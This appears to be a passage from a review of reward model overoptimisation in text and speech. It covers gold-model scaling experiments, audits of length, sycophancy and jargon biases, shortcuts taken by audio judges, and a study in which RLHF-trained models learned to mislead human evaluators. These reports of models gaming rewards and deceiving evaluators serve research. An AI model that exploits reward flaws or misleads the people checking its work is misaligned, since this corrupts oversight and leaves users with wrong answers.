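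## Text experiments with a simulated judge

To test these explanations, researchers need to track true quality as optimisation gets stronger, but collecting enough human ratings is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of the raters. Many later experiments on text models copy their design.

### A judge that defines quality

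The large "gold" model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing. On the rest they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model throughout.

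When people supply the labels, a policy that becomes wordy may be following a bias in their choices. Here the labels come from a gold model whose scores define quality, so they cannot be biased. They also contain no random errors, so any mismatch between the gold and proxy scores comes from the proxy's failure to learn the gold model's preferences. The proxy stays fixed while the policy changes, so any rise or fall in the gold score comes from optimisation.

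Optimisation causes the damage only when the proxy has errors, because a proxy that matched the gold model perfectly would be safe to optimise at any strength. In this experiment, the errors were ordinary learning errors, with no human bias involved.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the base policy. The square root is a natural choice because it makes early gains roughly linear. When $\eta$ is small, optimisation raises average true quality $V$ by about $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(V,r)$, while the KL divergence grows as $\eta^2\sigma_r^2/2$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward $r$. Eliminating $\eta$ gives

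$$\text{gain} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(V,r)}{\sigma_r}\, d$$

Further from the base policy, the gold score bends downwards. Two formulas fitted the measurements well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The score is zero for the base policy, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ sets how fast that gain shrinks.

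The best-of-N formula is better supported than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $N = 60{,}000$. They note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

Setting each derivative to zero gives the peaks:

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
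|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $d = a/2b$ | $d = e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | $d = a/b$ | $d = e^{a/b}$ |

(A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum best-of-N score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

The invented coefficients in this example are $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ for best-of-N, and $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$ for reinforcement learning. Best-of-N peaks at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, with a gold score of 1.25. The paper sets the KL divergence of best-of-N to its upper bound, $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. At 60,000 samples the score is still 1.16. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples, which is too many for best-of-N to reach the worst of the decline in practice.

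Reinforcement learning has no such protection. With these coefficients, its gold score peaks at 1.48 at a KL divergence of 55 and falls back to the base policy's score at a divergence of 403. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a long run can pass both points.

The position of the reinforcement learning peak is also very sensitive to the coefficients. Lowering $b$ from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to 403 and doubles its height. The same change moves the best-of-N peak only from 6.25 to 11. A small error in the fitted coefficients could therefore lead to a badly wrong estimate of when to stop training.

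### What moves the peak

Later papers sometimes misreport these results. Gao and colleagues found that overoptimisation lessens with larger reward models and with larger datasets. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), a study of combining several reward models, reports this correctly, but *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) says that overoptimisation worsens in both cases.

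With the policy and the amount of data fixed, larger proxies gave higher gold scores, which declined more slowly. In the reinforcement learning fits, the same $a$ worked for every proxy size, and only $b$ changed, falling smoothly as the proxy grew.

More data also helped, though the coefficients followed no clean pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially, so the proxies needed more varied labelled answers rather than more training time.

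Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, so they could easily have missed a trend.

Surprisingly, adding a KL penalty raised proxy scores at a given distance from the base policy but did not improve gold scores. The penalty kept the policy closer to the base policy, much as ending the run early would have. If this holds generally, a small $\beta$ does harm only by letting the policy move further away. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could depend heavily on their training settings, and they left the penalty out of all their other reinforcement learning runs.

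They also caution against using KL divergence to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

### Why quality falls

Independent Gaussian error in the proxy cannot explain the decline in the gold score, because it only makes the gain smaller. If the gold score is normally distributed and the error has the same variance, the gold score rises on average by half as much as the proxy score.

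Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained on answers whose quality rises with length may keep rewarding longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping. They did not test this interpretation, but *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports an experiment that fits it well, in which the reward was the length of the answer, with no preference labels. The gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 PPO steps and then fell steadily as the answers kept growing.

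Reward models can be much less accurate on text that no person would write. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless strings that would score highly on leading reward models trained to predict preferences. For one of these models, which had ranked first on a public benchmark, over 97% of the strings the search produced scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random strings scored very low, so the model overrates particular strings that optimisation can find, rather than all unfamiliar text.

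This is evidence about the reward model more than about ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues applied no KL penalty and deliberately searched outside natural language. A policy that starts from fluent text would almost never produce such strings, which is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' failure to find high-scoring sequences that were also reasonably probable.

### Newer versions of the experiment

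Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old, but newer studies still use their design. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used a gold model built on Llama 3 and found that the decline came earlier when the proxy was less accurate. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used either an 8-billion-parameter reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano, a small general-purpose model, as the gold judge.

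Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment in four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers from the latest policy. The researchers then trained a new proxy of 70 or 160 million parameters and used PPO to optimise a policy against it, with a very weak KL penalty. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 and ended below the base policy's level. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large KL divergences, although some overoptimisation remained with every method they tried.

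Training each proxy on all the labels collected so far worked best, which might only mean that more data helps. But the collapse also disappeared when the proxy was trained on only the newest batch of labels, which was no larger than the first. The judge and the number of labels were the same as before, but the labels now covered the kind of answers that an optimised policy gives. This is probably the best evidence in these experiments that unfamiliar answers caused the collapse.

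Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In a simplified model where true quality is normally distributed, they prove that no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of true quality, and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the data limit the gain, and optimising harder cannot raise that limit. Even with $p = 1$, 600 comparisons support a KL divergence of only about 7, and 300,000 support about 13.

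They then tested how the amount of data, $M$, affects the results, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. The pattern persisted when about a third of the labels were flipped at random. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that returns diminish as data increases.

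Aouad and colleagues enlarged their dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. The improvement may come as much from the range of prompts as from the number of comparisons. They did not train a policy, and used only best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates $\pi_\eta$.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

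In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found much the same rise and fall with DPO and similar methods, even though these have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 pairs of summaries with human preferences. Besides DPO they tested IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers, and SLiC, which stops pushing a pair apart once the margin is large enough. They ran each method with seven values of $\beta$, giving KL budgets from tight to loose. GPT-4 replaced the gold reward model as judge, comparing the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

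Win rates generally rose and then fell as the KL budget loosened. With loose budgets, models usually peaked after about a quarter of a pass through the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately, whereas the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or none. The formula with $\log d$ fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ did about equally well, so these data give little reason to prefer either of Gao and colleagues' two curves.

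Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to what the preference pairs leave undecided. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the base policy gives the first two equally often. The data contain two comparisons between those two, and each wins once. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between their probabilities, so it is lowest whenever the two are equal. A policy that gives each half the time minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives each 1% of the time and the third answer 98% of the time. Unlike the answers in Rashidinejad and Tian's examples, which had too few comparisons, the third answer has none.

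In small simulations, all three methods moved probability onto sequences outside the data. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how much it contributed to the decline in the summaries.

Human bias could also have contributed, since people supplied these labels. For example, raters who liked longer summaries would have pushed the models towards longer ones. Rafailov and colleagues tested a correction for length and found that it changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not prevent the decline. The runs at all seven values of $\beta$ used the same labels, so the differences between them come from optimisation strength, even if the labels helped to determine which way the models drifted.

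### What a simulated judge leaves out

The gold model stands in for human judges, but it can also misjudge answers. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the prompt asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the proxy scored the correct one, "A sponge", highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy scored a sentence about a tornado highest, and its gold score was −0.34. Among 30,000, the highest-scoring answer was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the correct answer.

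A gold model may also be least reliable on the strange answers that a policy tends to produce once it has moved far from the base policy, so people are most likely to disagree with its scores on the falling part of the curve. The gold model might give too low a score to an odd answer that people would accept, or it might share a fault with the proxy, in which case both scores would keep rising while real quality fell. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real settings.

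The design also removes the human bias that many explanations of reward hacking rely on. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not capture any gap between what labellers choose and what people want. The experiments establish that strong optimisation of an imperfectly learned reward can lower quality even when the labels are unbiased, but they cannot show how much of the damage in a deployed chatbot comes from biased labels.

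Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, replaced the gold model with human ratings, using datasets in which several people had scored the same summaries, translations or stories. They reweighted these items towards those with high proxy scores and tracked the average human rating. In the notation used here, their formula for the gain is $Ad + Bd^2$, which has the same shape as the best-of-N curve when $B$ is negative. It predicted ratings on new items better than a straight line in $d$ did. But they tested it only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, and choosing the better of two answers corresponds to about 0.19, so the human data provide no evidence about the peak or the decline.

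All of this evidence comes from text. No published experiment in speech or music appears to have used a gold model to label data for smaller proxies and then tracked quality during optimisation. *SMART* (2025), a study of music generation, optimised an automatic aesthetic score for longer and without a KL penalty. The score rose and the outputs became less varied, but the study had no gold judge to measure whether the music got worse.

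The closest audio experiment is by Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*. They used GRPO to train a speech denoising model, with a reward from a network trained to predict listeners' ratings. Over three runs without a KL penalty, the predicted rating rose by 0.26 points, while PESQ, an automatic measure that compares the output with a clean recording, fell by an average of 0.23. The fall in PESQ varied considerably between runs, and there was no listening test. The result also depends on the choice of judge. Scores from NISQA, another network that predicts listeners' ratings, rose by 0.34 points after training, so the speech would have seemed to improve if NISQA had been the gold judge.

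## Audits of preference data and reward models in text and speech

Simulated judges leave out any biases human raters have. Audits look for those biases without training a policy. Researchers count features in real preference data, or test a reward model on pairs of answers that differ in one known way. The text studies below examine preference labels, many of them human, and the reward models trained on those labels. The speech studies examine general-purpose audio-language models used as judges, and reward models whose labels came from a fixed rule or from GPT-4, with very few human comparisons.

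### Length and agreement in the labels

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) measured how often the preferred answer was the longer one in three datasets. The rate was 55.7% for WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions, and 59.6% for Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes. It was highest, at 63.1%, for RLCD, which has no human labels because its pairs came from prompting a language model to write better and worse replies.

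Reward models trained on these datasets relied on length more than such modest figures suggest. Across eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD. WebGPT had the weakest skew toward longer answers but the strongest correlation, perhaps because its reward model learned little else. It predicted 61.5% of choices correctly, compared with about 56% for always picking the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues also found that the reward models' confidence was near zero on most training pairs. Where a model was confident, it mostly favoured the longer answer, even when that was the wrong choice.

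They then removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The correlation between length and reward fell to about zero for WebGPT and Stack Exchange, though accuracy on WebGPT also fell, to 52.6%. For RLCD the correlation fell only to 0.62, so a reward model can learn to favour longer answers even when length does not predict the label overall.

Agreement with the user is harder to count, because someone has to read each answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. A simple regression on these features correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choice 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

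With the other features held equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always first, and truthfulness also helped an answer win. A six-point effect is small in the labels, but it corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of 0.24, which multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 3.3 at $\eta = 5$.

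However, agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three human preference datasets. A language model graded how far each answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. In a separate check, its judgements of inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of items. The table shows, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more validating minus the share in which it was less validating.

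| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Excluding ties, the more validating answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the claim that raters generally like flattery. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is a striking exception, but some of these cells may contain little more than 100 examples, so individual figures could be off by several percentage points.

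Differences between the datasets may come from how people were asked for their judgments. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, HH-RLHF crowdworkers judged as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. This loosely fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people are more sycophantic when judging answers to their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in their questions and the models that answered them.

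### Five features, one at a time

Counting features in existing data cannot show whether people like a feature or something that tends to accompany it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. They tested length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which here means making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

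For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each to exaggerate the feature. For jargon, for example, a sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". GPT-4o then rewrote the exaggerated answer to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. They didn't use the original answer in the comparison because rewriting can change other things, such as how polished the text is, and those changes would affect only one side of the pair.

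Four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the pairs. All four had learned from Skywork, a large collection of preference data. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. Let $\Delta s_i$ be the exaggerated answer's score minus the plain answer's score on pair $i$, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most people chose the exaggerated answer and 0 otherwise. The study reports two rates:

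$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\Delta s_i > 0), \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}(\Delta s_i > 0) - h_i\,\big|$$

Skew is how often the reward model favours the exaggerated answer, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people.

The reward models favoured the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people did so in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models also favoured the vague answer in about 61% of pairs. Their strongest preference was for structured answers, which they favoured in 89.5% of pairs, but people shared this preference, and miscalibration was only about 15%. The reward models chose the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five features.

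Reward model error does not explain all of that disagreement. The paper rates agreement between its human judges on a scale where a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Random votes would average 75% on this scale, and the judges scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy. When people disagree this much, even an excellent reward model would often differ from the majority of three. The overall gap on length, 60.1% against 33.7%, is better evidence of a fault in the reward models than disagreement on individual pairs. On jargon, the human votes were more consistent and miscalibration was above 50%, compared with the roughly 49% that choices unrelated to people's would have produced.

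The rewriting may also have changed more than one feature. In the paper's example of vagueness, the vague answer is a series of labelled points, while the specific one is continuous prose. Since the reward models strongly favour structure, this difference in format may explain some of their apparent preference for vagueness.

When Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to three general-purpose language models acting as judges, the models chose the sycophantic answer 75–85% of the time. This matters because developers often use such models to label preference data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five more recent, high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found biases related to answer order and biases towards the styles of particular models.

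### Does skew in the data predict the errors?

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for a source of bias in 2,500 training pairs from Skywork. When only one answer was structured, it was labelled the better answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The paper calls these choices human, but Skywork combines several datasets, and some of its labels probably didn't come from people.

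The study does not calculate how well skew in the training data predicts miscalibration across features. Of the two features compared above, structure had the larger skew but the lowest miscalibration, while jargon had a small skew and very high miscalibration. WebGPT similarly combined a weak length skew with a strong length correlation. Five features are too few to establish a trend, but the size of a feature's skew in the labels seems to be a poor guide to how badly a reward model will misjudge it.

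On the rewritten pairs, the paper reports an average correlation between the five features and preferences of −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data. That is plausible, but the comparison of rates exaggerates the effect. Answers in the training data differ in many ways, so an answer with a list is preferred only if the rest of it is good enough. In the rewritten pairs, little else differs, so a reward model that adds 0.01 points for a list would score the answer with the list higher in every such pair. A rise from 65.5% to 89.5% is therefore possible without any amplification, because skew measures how often the score rises, not by how much.

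Reward models may have learned to favour jargon because technical words often came with expert answers, which raters rightly preferred, rather than because raters were biased towards jargon. Labels slightly favoured jargon in the training data, but people rejected it when it was the main difference between responses. On this explanation, the labels would be sound, but the reward model would have learned to reward the jargon instead of the expertise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make the same point about agreement. When the data is full of valid claims, labels can reward validation for good reasons and still teach a reward model to score agreement highly in general.

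### Labels that depend on the rater's state

Raters' judgments might also vary with how they feel. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who spend long periods labelling distressing material or working under other sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. Their proposal concerns changes in the same rater over time, rather than the well-documented stable differences between raters.

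If a fraction $f$ of labels come from raters in such a state, and the state raises the chance of choosing a validating answer by $\delta$, the overall chance rises by $f\delta$. In one of the paper's illustrations, $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, so an even choice becomes 53% to 47%, a score gap of 0.12. At $\eta = 5$, that gap would raise a behaviour from 30% of answers to 44%.

Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this shift. If the raters share an employer or a schedule, their errors may be correlated, which makes the shift harder to measure precisely. By the paper's calculation, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

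These numbers are illustrative. The paper has a hypothesis, five predictions and an audit plan, but no data. Its evidence that annotators work under strain comes mainly from content moderation, and it acknowledges that little is known about strain among people who rank chatbot answers. The most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing it would require records on individual raters that companies keep private.

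The proposed pilot study could not test the cause either. It would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly released language model, on 200 prompts to see whether the measures of emotional style are reliable. GPT-4o rated new comparisons for the DPO stage, so a change in style there would provide little evidence about tired human raters.

### Audio-language models as judges of speech

Developers also use audio-language models to judge speech, assuming the models base their verdicts on the sound. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested six such judges on emotion, language, naturalness and speaker similarity. They used three common set-ups but did not test every attribute in each. They did not train the judges further, and used human labels only to check most of the judges' answers.

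In the first set-up, a text description replaces the recording. It contains a transcript, details about the speaker and phrases such as "mean pitch is high", and may include a specialist classifier's label. Given only the acoustic phrases, the judges chose the correct emotion from eight options 13–19% of the time, close to the 12.5% expected by chance. Adding the classifier's label raised the accuracy of five of the judges to 80%, the same as the classifier's, so they were probably copying it.

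The researchers then gave the judges a false label along with the actual recording. Emotion accuracy fell to 10% or lower for five of the six judges.

| Judge | Emotion accuracy, recording only | Emotion accuracy, recording and false label | Naturalness: same position chosen after swap | Naturalness: choice matched listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 47% | 10% | 42% | 69% |
| GPT-Audio | 29% | 0% | 76% | 52% |
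| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35% | 0% | 55% | 58% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 13% | 5% | 100% | 50% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 68% | 38% | 87% | 53% |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 17% | 0% | 87% | 48% |

Qwen3-Omni-Thinking and Voxtral, two of the five judges, had little accuracy to lose because they were near chance with the recording alone. Gemini's drop from 47% to 10% is more informative because it had been able to recognize some of the emotions from the audio.

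False language labels misled the judges much less. Four judges still named the language correctly at least 97% of the time. Park and colleagues attribute this to the judges hearing the language in the recording, but the judges may instead have identified it from the transcript included in the description. Five judges could identify the language at least 96% of the time from the transcript and speaker details alone, and most rejected the false label even without audio.

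The second set-up is cleaner in this respect because it gives the judge a recording and a reference label without the description. In the emotion task, the effect of a false label depended heavily on where it appeared in the prompt. GPT-Audio repeated the false label 45% of the time when it came after the question and 99% of the time when it appeared as a hint in the scoring instructions. In the language task, most judges repeated false labels no more often than chance, but Audio-Flamingo-3 repeated the false hint 89% of the time, even though it identified the language almost perfectly from the recording alone.

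In the third set-up, the judge compares two clips and then compares them again in the opposite order. A judge that picks the same position both times has preferred a different clip each time. Random choice would produce this result for half the pairs, so a same-position rate near 50% is not evidence that the judge is using the audio. The naturalness test used 60 pairs whose average listener ratings differed by at least one point on the MOS scale. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking picked the same position every time. Even Gemini, the best judge, chose the clip that listeners had rated higher in only 69% of trials.

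Performance on one comparison is a poor predictor of performance on another. Audio-Flamingo-3 chose the angry clip over the neutral one 95% of the time when asked about emotion, but always chose the clip in the same position when asked which was cleaner. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct chose the noisier clip in 74% of trials on the latter task.

The input format also affects position bias. In these tests, the two clips were joined into one recording. When Gemini received them as separate files, it chose the same position on speaker similarity 100% of the time, up from 17%. Separate files reduced GPT-Audio's position bias on naturalness, but its choices still matched listeners' choices only about half the time.

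### Preference pairs for spoken dialogue

A dedicated reward model can do better than a general-purpose judge, but its quality depends on its training pairs. *SDiaReward* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained one for spoken dialogue on about 11,600 pairs and held back another 1,700 for testing. A rule decided the winner of each pair, without a person comparing the two sides.

Most preference pairs compare a real conversation with a synthetic version of the same words, and the real one is always labeled as preferred. The real recordings come from YouTube interviews and podcasts, acted dialogue, and studio speech. A single speech generator produced the synthetic versions by cloning the speakers' voices. The other pairs compare speaking styles. Language models wrote formal dialogues and then rewrote them to sound conversational, adding fillers such as "yeah" and "uh". The same speech generator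 voiced both versions, and the conversational one is always labeled as preferred.

General-purpose judges did well on style. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the conversational version in 98.8% of pairs and GPT-4o Audio in 98.0%. When the choice was between real and synthetic speech, Gemini chose the real recording in 72.6% of pairs and GPT-4o Audio in 51.1%, barely better than chance. Lu and colleagues infer that such judges rely more on the words than on the sound. The style result fits this, since the conversational version's fillers would appear in a transcript. But choosing synthetic speech is a mistake only if the real recording was better, and listeners did not always think it was. On 20 randomly chosen pairs from the two types combined, people agreed with the labels 76.7% of the time.

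The larger version of SDiaReward agreed with the labels on 96.7% of test pairs, and on all YouTube pairs. If the small human sample is representative, the reward model matches the labelling rule more closely than people do, so it may be using cues that people do not treat as signs of quality.

The pairs contain several possible cues to the label. Real recordings carry room acoustics and background noise. The researchers cleaned the recordings, and voice cloning may have copied some of what remained, but neither step guarantees that the synthetic versions sound the same in these respects. The synthetic versions were also about 14% longer in total (110 hours against 96), so faster delivery or shorter pauses could predict the label. A smaller version of the reward model was right on 99.4% of YouTube pairs but only 55.4% of acted dialogue pairs, which suggests that it relied on something specific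 to the YouTube material.

Lu and colleagues tested for such shortcuts with three speech generators that had not contributed to the training pairs. The larger model still preferred the real recording in 91–98% of pairs, so it is unlikely to have learned only the quirks of one generator. It could still have relied on cues in the real recordings, since every pair included one.

The scores vary with the type of recording. The median score was about −0.24 for real studio speech, and real YouTube speech clustered around +0.8. Synthetic speech from one of the unfamiliar generators averaged +0.29, above the median for real studio speech. The researchers interpret this as the model adapting to how expressive each kind of speech is. They also warn that recording characteristics could become shortcuts if someone optimised a policy against the scores.

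Speech data can also inherit biases from text. In *SageLM*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a speech judge using a dataset of about 325,000 examples. For the examples about content, they took written answers rated by GPT-4 and used seven speech generators to convert them to audio. If GPT-4 gave higher ratings to long or flattering answers, those answers are also rated higher in the spoken pairs. A long list that is easy to skim on a page would also keep its high rating when read aloud.

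### From an opening to a hack

Several of these shortcuts occur in both text and speech. Answer order affects text reward models and audio judges, and style markers, such as lists or spoken fillers, can raise a score whatever the content. Copying a label supplied in the prompt resembles sycophancy. Shortcuts based on background noise, room acoustics, traces of a speech generator, or whether clips are joined or separate occur only in audio. Length can affect scores in both, but sometimes in opposite directions. Text reward models often score longer answers higher, whereas SDiaReward's pairs may favour quicker speech.

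A policy can exploit a shortcut only if it controls the feature involved. It can write longer answers or insert fillers, but it cannot choose its clip's position in the comparison. A judge that always picks the first clip gives a useless reward, but the policy cannot raise that reward by changing its output. A judge that copies an emotion classifier is easier to exploit, because speech that fools the classifier will also fool the judge.

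A reward model can disagree with people about a feature without giving a policy an incentive to exploit the disagreement. The reward models in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues favoured jargon in 47.5% of pairs, so on average they were roughly indifferent to it. This is a real error, because people disliked jargon, but it gives a policy little reason to add it. The incentive is clearer for length and vagueness, which the reward models favoured in most pairs. Both the reward models and people favoured structure, so the danger there is that a policy would add more of it than people want.

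Whether training exploits a flaw in the reward model also depends on what the policy already produces and on the training algorithm. GPT-4o's rewrites may differ in ways that another policy's answers rarely do, and a speech generator that never produces room noise cannot learn to produce more of it. If SDiaReward gives every reply in a YouTube conversation an extra point, GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's average, but a bonus for one noisy reply among clean ones would remain.

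Audits can still help to predict what optimisation will do. For example, the reward tilts that Shapira and colleagues measured helped to predict the effects of best-of-N. But researchers can only audit features they think of, so none of these audits would have found the meaningless strings that leading text reward models score highly.

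## Human checks of trained text models and the record of deployed assistants

An audit can find flaws in a reward model, but testing whether a policy trained on that reward will fool people requires having people judge its answers before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known correct answers so they could tell when the judges were wrong. After training, people approved more of the answers, although the answers were hardly more accurate. A later re-examination of the code considerably weakened this result.

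### Training towards approval

The study used a reading task from the QuALITY dataset and a programming task from the APPS benchmark. Each reading question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens and two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy chose an answer and argued for it. For each programming problem, a program counted as correct only if it passed all of the tests, 34 on average.

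For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on answers and supporting arguments. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for programming, so they automatically gave a program one point if it passed the problem's two easiest tests. This imitated the people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

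The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and sampled 250 questions per task. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers could see the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. In the programming task, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

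| Reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose with any of the rewards. In programming, approval and error rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approval must have gone to wrong programs. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. They were not much better than chance before training, which suggests three minutes was too short to check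 a long passage.

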